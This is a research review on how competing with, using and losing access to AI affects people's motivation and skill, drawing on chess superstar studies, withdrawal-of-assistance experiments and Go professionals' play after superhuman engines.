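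Chess allows a more precise measure of performance, because an engine can estimate how much each move damages a player's position. Bilen and Matros used Stockfish to analyze more than 2 million moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019. They counted Bobby Fischer, Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov, Magnus Carlsen and Hou Yifan as superstars. Players facing one of them gave up an extra 2.9 hundredths of a pawn per move, compared with a usual average of 17 to 25 hundredths. They were also 18 percentage points more likely to lose the game. These results held after Bilen and Matros adjusted for the complexity of the positions. But a stronger opponent sets harder problems, and the complexity measure may miss some of that difficulty, so the extra errors are weak evidence of discouragement.

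Games between the other players are more informative, because the superstar affects them only by being in the tournament. The others played more accurately than usual when the superstar was slightly ahead of the field, and less accurately when the superstar was far ahead. The average error was 16.6 in events with Carlsen, the least dominant of the five, and 17.8 in comparable events without him. It was 22.5 in events with Hou, the most dominant, and 21.1 without her. However, there were only four tournaments with Hou and six without, and the players at Carlsen's events had higher ratings than those at the comparison events. Bilen and Matros adjusted for who was playing, but they call their evidence correlative.

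Tournament records also leave out anyone who stayed away. In a study cited by Bilen and Matros, Nikolay Archak found that competitors on Topcoder, a site for programming contests, tend to avoid contests with superstars. Elite chess players have a strong reason not to do this, because declining an invitation means giving up a guaranteed payment and perhaps future invitations.

### When the better performer is a machine

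In 2019 Alap Kshirsagar and colleagues had people compete for money against a robot arm in a tedious counting task. When the robot performed better, people rated themselves as less competent, liked the robot less and tried slightly less hard, though the evidence for the drop in effort was weak.

Being beaten by a machine can also motivate people to do better. *Human vs. machine*, a 2021 paper, describes two studies in which researchers led people to believe that an artificial agent had outperformed or underperformed them, first on a test of mental control and then on an intelligence test. People who thought the machine had beaten them performed better afterwards, provided they didn't feel threatened by it or uncomfortable with it.

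Neither of these experiments compared losing to a machine with losing to a person, but Reich and Teeny compared the two as sources of creative work. They showed people the same joke, drawing, poem or story, and told some that another participant had made it and others that an AI had. Those who thought an AI had made it were more confident that they could do better, even when the work was a poem by Robert Frost. After reading a story, 23.5 percent of them were willing to write one, against 14.5 percent of those who thought a person had written it. Their extra confidence did not reflect greater skill, since in one experiment where people wrote captions for a cartoon, independent raters found the AI group's captions no funnier than the other group's.

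The boost to people's confidence seems to come from their low opinion of the AI's creative ability. When Reich and Teeny used a factual paragraph about rain, people rated the AI and the human author as about equally capable, and crediting one rather than the other made no difference to their confidence. In two further experiments, describing the author as emotionally deeper or more authentic lowered people's confidence, whether the author was an AI or a human. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. If people come to see AI as the better writer, the boost should shrink and may reverse.

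In some activities, people may not compare themselves with an AI at all. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, a 2026 study of physical activity, compared human and AI exercise partners. Human partners motivated people through rivalry and a sense of mutual duty, but sometimes discouraged them. People did not see the AI partners as credible targets for comparison, and valued them more for steady encouragement. This may be because AI does not exercise, in which case the result would not carry over to activities that AI does perform, such as writing or programming.

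Machines may also be less motivating opponents for reasons unrelated to their skill. The meta-analysis *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026) found that people felt less motivated and less positive when they played a computer instead of a human. The experiments it pooled did not fully examine the effect of the opponent's strength, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from losing.

*Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025) is a registered trial that measures motivation directly. The researchers plan to have 900 people design a book cover, 600 of them with another participant and 300 with ChatGPT. Each person will then choose between another creative task and a repetitive one. As of June 2026 the registry entry contained no results, and the trial may run until January 2029. It tests how people respond to working with an AI, not to being outdone by one. To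 test the effect of being outdone, researchers would have to show two groups the same superior work, in a field where people already accept that AI is better, and tell only one group that a machine produced it.

### Whether a machine hurts less than a person

Festinger and Tesser both give reasons to expect that being outperformed by a machine will hurt less than being outperformed by a person. The machine is too far ahead to be a natural standard, as a car is for a runner, and it isn't a friend or a colleague.

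On the other hand, a human star has slumps and eventually retires, while an engine is available on every player's phone and keeps getting better. The first-year accounting students could hope to catch up with the star they read about, but no Go player can match KataGo through study. An AI assistant can also produce its own version of whatever a person is working on, which makes the comparison hard to avoid. According to HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work*, people judge their own performance against a machine's, as they would against another person's.

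The evidence on the size of the gap is also mixed. If Festinger was right, an AI should discourage people most when it is about as good as they are, and less when it is far better. Bilen and Matros found something closer to the opposite in tournaments, where people played better when the superstar was slightly better than the others and worse when the superstar was far better. This may be because tournament players cannot ignore someone who will probably win first prize, however much better she is.

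It matters whether the machine competes with people for the same reward. The Go program KataGo does not enter human tournaments, and professionals can treat it as separate from their own competition. But an AI that proves a theorem takes the discovery away from the mathematician who was working on it, even if she never compares her ability with the machine's.

People may hardly see an AI that helps them as a competitor. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), five of the students interviewed from an introductory programming course said AI relieved the frustration of being stuck. One of them also found it "really tempting" to use AI to get an assignment done, where the risk is more that AI does the student's work than that it discourages the student.

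The table applies three groups of theories to the roles an AI can play. Most of these theories are older than modern AI, so the entries are inferences from them.

| Role of the AI | Helplessness | Competence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | People who keep trying to beat it and failing become passive. A handicap that lets their effort affect the result protects them. | Certain defeat gives people no sense of being effective, so they lose interest. An even contest restores it. | People who see the machine as something apart lose little confidence. Those who measure themselves against it, or lose a prize to it, are discouraged. |
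| Helper | People stay active if the result still depends on what they do. They may become passive if good results come regardless. | Feedback they can act on raises motivation. Success they credit to the AI does little for their belief in themselves. | Help in the background does little harm. Seeing a better version beside every attempt lowers confidence. |
| Replacement | People stop working for pay or recognition that no longer depends on their effort. This spreads if they expect machines to take over everything else. | People who worked mainly for pay or to be useful lose their motive. Those who enjoy the activity may continue. | People whose identity rests on being the best are hurt most, and may decide that the skill no longer matters to them. Those who compare themselves only with other people are hurt least. |

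## Experiments that give people AI help and then take it away

People who work with an AI assistant may later be less able or less willing to do the same work alone. Researchers can test both by giving the assistant to a random half of their participants, taking it away, and then setting everyone the same problems. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people, which measured how often people gave up and how often they answered correctly.

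### Ten minutes of help

In their first experiment, 354 people in the United States worked through 15 fraction problems online. The problems started with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. About half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. Liu and colleagues had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone worked on the last three problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem by pressing a button.

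The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and a better design. In the third, which tested reading comprehension, 201 people read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions. The AI group had help available for five questions and then none for the other three. The table shows how people did once the help had gone.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
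|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues wanted participants who could do basic fractions, so they excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the test removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept weak participants like those excluded from the control group.

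In the second experiment, everyone first worked on three easy problems without help, and Liu and colleagues used those problems to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, about 12 and 13 percent. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance (*P* = 0.019). The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in skipping to a rise of about six points.

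In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped statistically significantly more problems than the control group, but the difference depends on a few people. The AI group skipped roughly 20 of its 255 test problems, and the control group only a few of its 249. When Liu and colleagues left out the two people in the AI group with the lowest scores, the group's skip rate fell from 8 to 6 percent. So there is fairly good evidence that brief AI help lowers performance immediately afterwards, and weaker evidence that it makes people give up.

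The two measures also overlap, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. Counting only attempted problems removes the overlap. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted (0.71 / 0.90) and the control group about 83 percent (0.77 / 0.93), so most of the six-point gap in overall solve rates remains.

Some of it may come from remembering particular sums. The first fraction problem in the test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also one of the practice problems, and the second test problem also contains 2/3 + 1/4. Working this sum out by hand a few minutes earlier gave people an advantage over those who had copied the result, even if it didn't make them better at fractions in general.

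### Low stakes and a sudden loss

Liu and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee of $2.60 or $3.40 and told them that it did not depend on their answers. People could therefore skip problems and finish sooner without losing pay. This was true of both groups, so it cannot explain why the AI group skipped more, but it may explain why a small change in willingness to work was enough to affect how many problems people skipped.

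The student in the earlier invented example shows why. With the AI gone, trying is worth *pV* + *u* − *c* to her and skipping is worth nothing, where *p* is her chance of success, *V* the value of a solution, *u* her enjoyment and *c* her effort. Suppose using the AI has made unaided work feel slightly harder, so *c* rises from 4 to 4.5.

| Value of a solution | Trying, *c* = 4 | Trying, *c* = 4.5 | What she does |
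|---|---:|---:|---|
| *V* = 10, an exam | 6 | 5.5 | Tries in both cases |
| *V* = 2, a survey with flat pay | 0.4 | −0.1 | Tries at first, then skips |

The same change in how work feels can make someone give up on a survey but have no visible effect on how she does in an exam. A student with an exam to pass, or a programmer whose code has to run, may therefore respond much less than Liu and colleagues' participants did. People may respond more when they do something only because they like it, since they have little outside reward to keep them going.

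People may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing ChatGPT. They were told that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. In the later experiments, the control group lost a sidebar at the same point, so that both groups saw the screen change. But the sidebar held only three worked examples they had already seen, or general reading tips, so few people probably minded losing it. Telling people in advance which problem would be the last with help would show how much the surprise matters.

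### People who took answers and people who took hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of the 308 people, 189 said they had mainly used it to get answers, 82 had asked for hints or clarifications, and 37 had not used it.

| Group | Solved in the test | Skipped in the test | Change in solving since the pretest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
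| Mainly took answers | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Took hints or clarifications | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

Participants chose whether to take answers or hints, so the comparison doesn't establish that answers do the harm or that hints are safe. Those who chose answers may have been less interested in fractions, or in more of a hurry, from the start. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in the pretest, which is some reassurance, but three easy problems are a poor test of how long someone will keep working.

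The people who ignored the assistant show how much such differences can matter. They practised alone, as the control group did, yet solved 89 percent of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77 percent. People who turn down answers are probably more able or more determined than average in ways that the pretest missed, since an unused chatbot is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. The same kind of selection could account for part of the gap between those who took answers and those who took hints.

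The 11-point fall among people who took answers does not show that they lost skill, either. The pretest had only one-step problems, while two of the three test problems had several steps, so scores could have fallen because the test was harder. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that most trials randomize which interface people get but let them decide how much thinking to hand over. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers have to give hints to some people and answers to others, as some have done in schools.

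### Boredom after writing with AI

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did office tasks such as drafting emails, writing a performance review or brainstorming, with or without AI. They then did a different task alone.

The AI improved the first piece of work. Performance reviews written with it were longer and more analytical, and emails were warmer. The people who had used it did no better than the others on the second task, and they enjoyed that task less. According to the researchers' summary in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 percent on average and their boredom rose by 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout stayed about the same. These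 figures come from questionnaires, so they show that people found the work duller, but not that they stopped doing it.

People's sense of control moved in the opposite direction, dropping while they worked with the AI and rising again when they worked alone. If the AI had made people feel that nothing they did mattered, they should have felt less in control afterwards.

Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. This explains why work with AI might be dull, but it doesn't by itself explain why people were bored once they had the interesting parts back. A better explanation is that people compared the work with the easier task they had just done with AI. After watching a good email appear in seconds, they may find writing one slow.

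Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak also told people how to use the AI. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes their experiment with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. One group did a writing task without AI, another worked on its own ideas with an AI, and a third copied and pasted the AI's response. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

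Copying from the AI lowered people's sense of owning the work by nearly 20 percent compared with writing by hand. It also lowered their sense that the work was meaningful and their confidence that they could do it without AI, each by nearly 10 percent. People who worked together with the AI gave about the same answers as those who wrote by hand. The researchers decided who copied, so this is better evidence that passive use itself makes a difference than the split between answers and hints is. But these results concern feelings, and people told to copy may feel differently from those who choose to.

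At first, those who copied reported up to 29 percent more enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result than the group that wrote by hand. After the second task, they were 21 percent less satisfied with the result than that group, and their confidence and sense of meaning stayed lower too. According to Penn State, going back to manual work does not easily undo the damage. But the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

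Two other projects had similar results. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reported that AI use lowered the sense of meaning and ownership among 408 people, though less among those who were happy in their jobs. In a working paper described by Brookings, another team ran the same experiment in both the United States and the Netherlands, with more than 3,600 people in all. When people thought an AI had done the creative part of a task, they found the task less meaningful and put in less effort. This suggests that people's beliefs about who did the interesting work may matter, in addition to the time they saved.

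### Learning a programming library

The fraction problems tested something most adults had learned at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what happens when people use AI while learning something new. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two small features with Trio, and half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

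The AI group scored 50 percent and the group without AI scored 67 percent, according to the AI company Anthropic's account of the trial. The gap was largest on debugging (finding out why a program fails). People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to resolve them, which may be how they learned to debug. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and that difference could be chance.

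The participants in this experiment had never used Trio, so they missed a chance to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Shen and Tamkin told them that a quiz would follow but also encouraged them to work as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to hand the work to the AI.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways people used the assistant. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65 percent, about the same as the people without AI. Four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 percent. Four others, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, were the slowest at 31 minutes and averaged 24 percent, so spending more time on a task does not guarantee learning. Each group had only two to seven people, so any of these averages could change a lot in another sample, and weaker programmers may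 have needed more help from the AI. Anthropic does not claim that these patterns of use caused the differences in scores.

### Experiments that found no harm

No independent team appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' experiments yet, but several have studied related questions and got different results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some students could use any AI tool, and the control group could use none. On a test then taken without AI, the students who had been given access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent. About three quarters of that advantage remained a week later.

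These students spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching. About half of those who used the AI mainly asked it to explain things, which gave them more contact with the material. In the fraction experiments, by contrast, people who copied an answer skipped the only activity that could have taught them anything. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had the AI write for them produced slightly better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later. This comparison, too, is between students who chose how to use the AI.

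Students with AI also enjoyed learning 13 percent more. This is consistent with the findings on boredom, because Contractor and Reyes asked how much students enjoyed the session when the AI was available. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people who copied text were also happier while they had the AI, and became less satisfied only afterwards.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues ran an experiment with higher stakes in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and paid up to 25,000 pesos, more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, for good work. AI access greatly raised the quality of the answers. Participants then answered questions about the problem without AI, again for pay. The AI group did no worse than the control group, and people with less education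 did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

However, the later questions were about the problem participants had just worked on. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants mostly had to solve new problems. Cruces and colleagues also estimate that 13 percent of the control group secretly used AI, which would make any harm from AI look smaller. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who put sustained effort into the task did much better in the follow-up than those who didn't.

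Some experiments found no effect on learning once the AI was taken away. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites a trial of 452 programming students in Munich. Students with AI did better on a 90-minute exercise, but a supervised test without it showed that they had learned neither more nor less than students who never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which people also benefited from AI while they had it but showed no detectable loss or gain in skill later.

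Together, these experiments make it hard to defend the general claim that AI use lowers competence. They provide much less evidence about persistence, because they mainly measured test scores and the quality of written work, and people can keep their scores up while becoming less willing to start a task.

### Longer studies

Most longer studies lack a comparable group without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which Rani and colleagues followed people over several weeks. Participants' accuracy before they received help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined from week to week. The study had no group that never used AI, so the decline could also have come from fatigue or waning interest.

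*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years and millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform after the release of ChatGPT. It compares problems that AI can easily solve with problems it cannot, and supervised with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. This is useful evidence that students substitute AI for their own effort outside the laboratory, where they have grades to worry about. The study cannot show how students felt about hard problems, or whether they would have tried them if AI had not existed.

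In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models. Web searches, which they had once found easy, now seemed cumbersome. They were less motivated to understand texts or polish their writing, put some tasks off, and accepted worse results because further effort seemed wasteful. But some found value in doing the work themselves. The participants were long-time AI users, so the study resembles normal life more than a ten-minute experiment does, but four days may be too short for old habits to return.

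### Why people might give up sooner

Learned helplessness does not explain these results well. People who become helpless have usually tried to control something and failed, but Liu and colleagues' participants got a correct answer whenever they asked. Wu and colleagues' participants felt more in control after they lost access to the AI. People who copied text were less confident, but this is a milder problem than helplessness because they may doubt that they can write well alone without believing that effort is useless.

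Substitution explains why so many people took the AI's answers during practice. It explains less about the test, when the AI gave no answers. It could still have affected the test if people skipped a problem hoping the assistant would return for the next one. They would have had reason to hope so, because the instructions had said only that it would be missing for some problems.

Lack of practice is the best explanation for the lower scores. The control group had worked through about a dozen fraction problems, or resolved its own errors in Trio, while many people with AI had not. Lack of practice can also explain some of the skipping, because people are more tempted to skip a problem when they have forgotten how to do it. But it cannot explain why Wu and colleagues' participants were bored, because their second task was different from the first and the control group had not practised it either.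 Missing one exercise is also unlikely to make an experienced communications manager lose confidence in her writing.

Contrast with easier work better explains the boredom and the drop in satisfaction. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see AI finish tasks in seconds come to expect tasks to take less time, so working alone then feels harder. They add that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, which would make them give up on problems they could have solved. Most plausibly, then, missing practice lowers competence, while contrast lowers the will to try. The existing data cannot distinguish between these two explanations for why people skip problems.

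An experiment could test whether people skip questions because they missed practice or because of the contrast between working with AI and then without it. Four groups would prepare for the same test. The first practises fractions alone, and the second practises with AI. The third reads worked solutions without AI, so it misses the practice but does not get answers on demand. The fourth practises fractions alone and then uses AI for an unrelated piece of writing, so it gets both the practice and the contrast. Contrast is the likely cause if the fourth group skips as many questions as the second, and missing practice is the likely cause if the third group does.

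Before each test problem, participants would estimate their chance of solving it and how long it would take. Comparing the estimates with their results would separate perceived competence from competence. The researchers would also pay a random half for correct answers, test some people immediately and others the next day, and tell everyone whether the AI was coming back. The explanations predict different results:

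| Explanation | What people would expect before a problem | What should happen to the extra skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | That trying harder will not improve their chances | It continues even when correct answers earn money |
| Substitution | That they could solve it, but the AI would be quicker | It stops when they know the AI will not return |
| Contrast | That it will take longer and be duller than it is | It shrinks with pay and fades by the next day |
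| Missing practice | That they will probably fail, and they are right | It lasts until they have practised |

Skipping in a paid session is only a rough measure of whether someone wants to do a task. Corgnet and colleagues, whose trial of work with ChatGPT is still under way, plan to record whether people will repeat a task without pay and to ask how competent and free they felt. If researchers added the choice to repeat a task unpaid to a test of unaided skill, and offered it again some weeks later, they could see whether people who had become worse at the task had also stopped wanting to do it.

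## Whether Go, chess and shogi players got better

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman engines for years but cannot use them during tournament games, so their tournament moves show what they can do without help. A modern engine can grade these moves as well as moves from games played long before strong engines existed.

### How an engine grades a move

To grade a move, researchers give an engine the position the player faced. The engine estimates the player's chance of winning after its own best move, and then after the move the player really made. The difference is what the move cost:

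loss = (win rate after the engine's move) − (win rate after the player's move)

Suppose a player would have a 54 percent chance of winning after the engine's move but has a 49 percent chance after her own. Her move is five percentage points worse, and some researchers subtract that difference from 100 to give her a score of 95. Each comparison starts from the current position, so a player who is losing badly can still make a perfect move.

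The average loss is a better measure of quality than the share of moves that match the engine's. In this invented example, two players make three moves each:

| Player | Loss on move 1 | Loss on move 2 | Loss on move 3 | Average loss | Moves matching the engine's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player B never finds the engine's favourite move, but plays better than player A.

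Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, checked this measure against a known case of cheating. A 13-year-old professional confessed to using an engine during an online tournament game. She lost an average of 1.0 percentage points per move over her first 50 moves in that game, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games.

A weakness of this measure is that losing a point lowers the win rate more in a close game than in a lopsided one. White moves second in Go and gets bonus points in return. On TuesdayBornWhale's computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board is 60 percent with a bonus of 7.5 points and 44 percent with 6.5. A single point therefore changes the win rate by 16 percentage points when the game is even, but a player who is far ahead can lose a point with almost no change. So it is reasonable to compare the tenth moves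 of games from 1980 and 2020, but misleading to compare tenth moves with 150th moves.

### The rise after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of publicly available superhuman engines in 2017.

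Their graph shows the average for all professionals, but not how far apart the players are. The essayist Karlsson mistook its margin of error for the range between weak and strong players, and wrote that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest from before AI. He later corrected this.

Shin and colleagues also recorded the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their archive. This move came earlier after the engines arrived, although one would expect it to come later every year as the archive grows and more openings have a precedent. The new moves also got better. Before AI, they reduced a player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did, and afterwards by only 0.09 more. Shin and colleagues suggest that engines led players to explore new moves and that exploring improved their play, but they leave cause and effect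 to future research.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at when the change happened, using 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals. The quality of their play barely changed between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of the free engine Leela Zero in October 2017, then improved markedly. So the defeat of a champion did not by itself noticeably improve or worsen other professionals' play.

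Unlike AlphaGo's published games, Leela Zero showed players alternatives to each move, the win rate after each, and how play might continue. Shin and colleagues conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning to learn from it. But Leela Zero also let professionals check their own games, so they may have benefited more from feedback on their own play than from seeing how the engine reasons.

South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, which gave Shin and colleagues a comparison group of professionals who had no access to engines for at least six months while serving. These players showed no clear improvement. This supports the view that engines caused the improvement seen in other players, although conscripts could play at most one tournament a month and probably practised less in every other way too.

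### Who gained most

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019 from several countries. An earlier version, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), reported nearly the same results for 750,990 moves in 25,033 games by 1,242 players.

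The study takes February 2017 as the turning point, when Leela, the forerunner of Leela Zero, became the first publicly available engine stronger than the best humans. Before then, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move in the opening. Afterwards they lost 0.76 points less, a 31 percent improvement that built up gradually over the following quarters. Mistakes that lost ten percentage points or more became about a third less common, and the worst mistake in each player's opening became 22 percent smaller.

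Choi and colleagues found no improvement in play after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than the professionals, so having a computer to play against was not enough to make players better.

Every group had access to strong engines, so Choi and colleagues compared players who probably used them more with those who probably used them less. Professionals under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more than older ones. Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 percentage points more than Japanese players. Japan had hosted no AlphaGo match and had shown much less interest in the program. Weaker professionals gained slightly more than stronger ones. The average loss fell by up to 49 percent among the lowest-ranked fifth and up to 45 percent among the top tenth.

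Younger players also began to win more of their games against older opponents, with their share of wins rising from 53.1 to 58.5 percent. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues found that younger players' chance of winning had risen by 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that increase. The rest may come from better play later in the game, or from something unrelated to engines.

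### Openings that everyone plays

Go players learn *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner that are supposed to give both sides a fair result. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked these sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021, using the first eight alternating moves in each quarter of the board. The five most popular sequences from before 2017 quickly went out of fashion. The most popular one afterwards had hardly ever appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7 percent of all the sequences professionals played. By the engine's estimates, the new favourites are fairer to both sides, which showed that some of what players had believed for generations was wrong.

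But professionals now choose from a narrower range of corner sequences. Before 2017, the four most common sequences made up 8 to 13 percent of the total. Their share then rose as high as 37 percent. The chance that two sequences picked at random from the same year were identical rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 67 percent of those started by players in the top tenth, compared with 53 percent in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players can make better use of an engine's suggestions because they are better at working out what to do next when the engine gives no explanation.

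This loss of variety is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that games became more novel. If many players drop the old sequences and take up the same new ones, their games differ from past games but resemble each other.

Players still often choose different moves from the engine's, though. Live in the Future describes how Shin Jin-seo studies KataGo's recommended moves every morning, which he calls "almost like an ascetic practice". Yet only 37.5 percent of his moves matched the engine's in the Korean league's study, and that was the highest rate among active players. The rate depends on which part of the game one counts. In the first 60 moves of the games that Shin and colleagues analyzed, about 40 percent of all professional moves matched KataGo's first choice.

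### The dispute over move 60

TuesdayBornWhale, the competitive player who doubts that engines have improved human play much, thinks professionals have mainly memorised better openings. A full game of Go lasts around 240 moves, and by TuesdayBornWhale's account the first 60 seldom decide it. A player makes perhaps five to ten real decisions in those 60 moves and otherwise follows familiar sequences. TuesdayBornWhale reads Shin and colleagues' 2021 results as showing no improvement after move 60, when positions become too varied to memorise. If that reading is right, players have copied the engine's moves without understanding them well enough to play better after the memorised sequences end.

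Shin and colleagues had considered this possibility in their 2023 paper and tested it in several ways:

- They left out every move that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked separately at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games differ from every earlier game, yet play had also improved between moves 21 and 50.
- They examined moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's first choice, when a memorised sequence should no longer help. These moves had improved as well.
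- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the archive, as if people had seen them before 2016. Human games still became more novel after that year.

TuesdayBornWhale replies that these tests treat Go too much like chess. Chess players can memorise whole-board positions, but Go players memorise sequences of moves in one corner. Early in the game the corners hardly affect one another, so four familiar sequences can produce a whole-board position that nobody has seen before. In one of TuesdayBornWhale's practice games, the whole-board position by move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games, yet at move 36 both players were still making local moves they knew by heart.

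Engines also often rate more than ten opening moves as about equally good, and a player can memorise several of them and the usual replies. This weakens the first and third tests, because a memorised move may not be the engine's top-rated one, and an opponent who avoids the top-rated move may still play one the player knows.

These objections are convincing because none of the four tests distinguishes a new combination of familiar corners from a position that a player has to think through. Choi and colleagues' 2025 results also suggest that memory plays a large part, because professionals now spend less time on standard sequences and more on the later stages of the game.

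The claim that the improvement stops at move 60 has less support. The 2023 paper did not cover later moves. The 2021 study did, but it numbered each player's moves separately. It found an improvement up to a player's 50th move, which is about the 100th move of the game, and none after that. The results do not agree perfectly, because Shin and colleagues' 2023 paper reported better play up to move 50 of the game but did not claim an improvement for moves 51 to 60.

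Choi and colleagues' 2021 paper provides another check. They estimated how much more younger players had improved than older ones over the first 30 moves, the first 60, the first 90 and so on. From these averages one can work out a rough figure for each block of 30 moves. The extra improvement was 0.183 percentage points per move over the first 60 moves and 0.169 over the first 90. For moves 61 to 90 alone, this implies

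3 × 0.169 − 2 × 0.183 = 0.141.

| Moves of the game | Extra improvement from move 1 to the end of the block | Implied extra improvement in the block |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1–30 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| 31–60 | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| 61–90 | 0.169 | 0.141 |
| 91–120 | 0.156 | 0.117 |

The younger players' advantage shrinks as the game goes on but lasts beyond move 60. These are rough figures without a margin of error, and they do not show how much the two groups improved together. The calculation becomes unreliable after move 120 because many games have ended by then. Over the first 180 moves, the younger players' extra improvement was only 0.053 points, which could be due to chance.

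Win rates may also understate improvement in the middle game. If both players now open better, they probably reach the middle game in closer positions, where each lost point lowers the win rate more. Suppose a player used to lose two points per move in lopsided games, where each lost point lowered her win rate by 4 percentage points. She now loses one point per move in close games, where each lost point lowers it by 8. Her measured loss is still 8 percentage points per move, even though she loses half as many points.

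TuesdayBornWhale thinks this kind of distortion doesn't matter when researchers compare moves from the same stage of the game. That is right only if games were equally close at that stage before and after 2017. Researchers could check by using KataGo's score estimates instead of its win rates.

It is fairly certain that professionals play better openings than they did before engines. There is some evidence that the improvement extends to about move 100, but no good evidence of improvement after that.

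### Telling understanding from recall

A memorised opening still counts as competence, because the player uses it without help and it can win games. But a player who also understands it should cope better when something unexpected happens.

Researchers could test this by showing players a familiar corner and changing a few stones elsewhere on the board so that the usual move becomes a mistake. Players who understand the sequence should choose another move instead of playing the usual one from memory. Researchers could also have an opponent make an unusual move that loses five points and see whether players find the reply that exploits it. For later stages of the game, they could use positions from around move 120 of unpublished games and count the points players lose.

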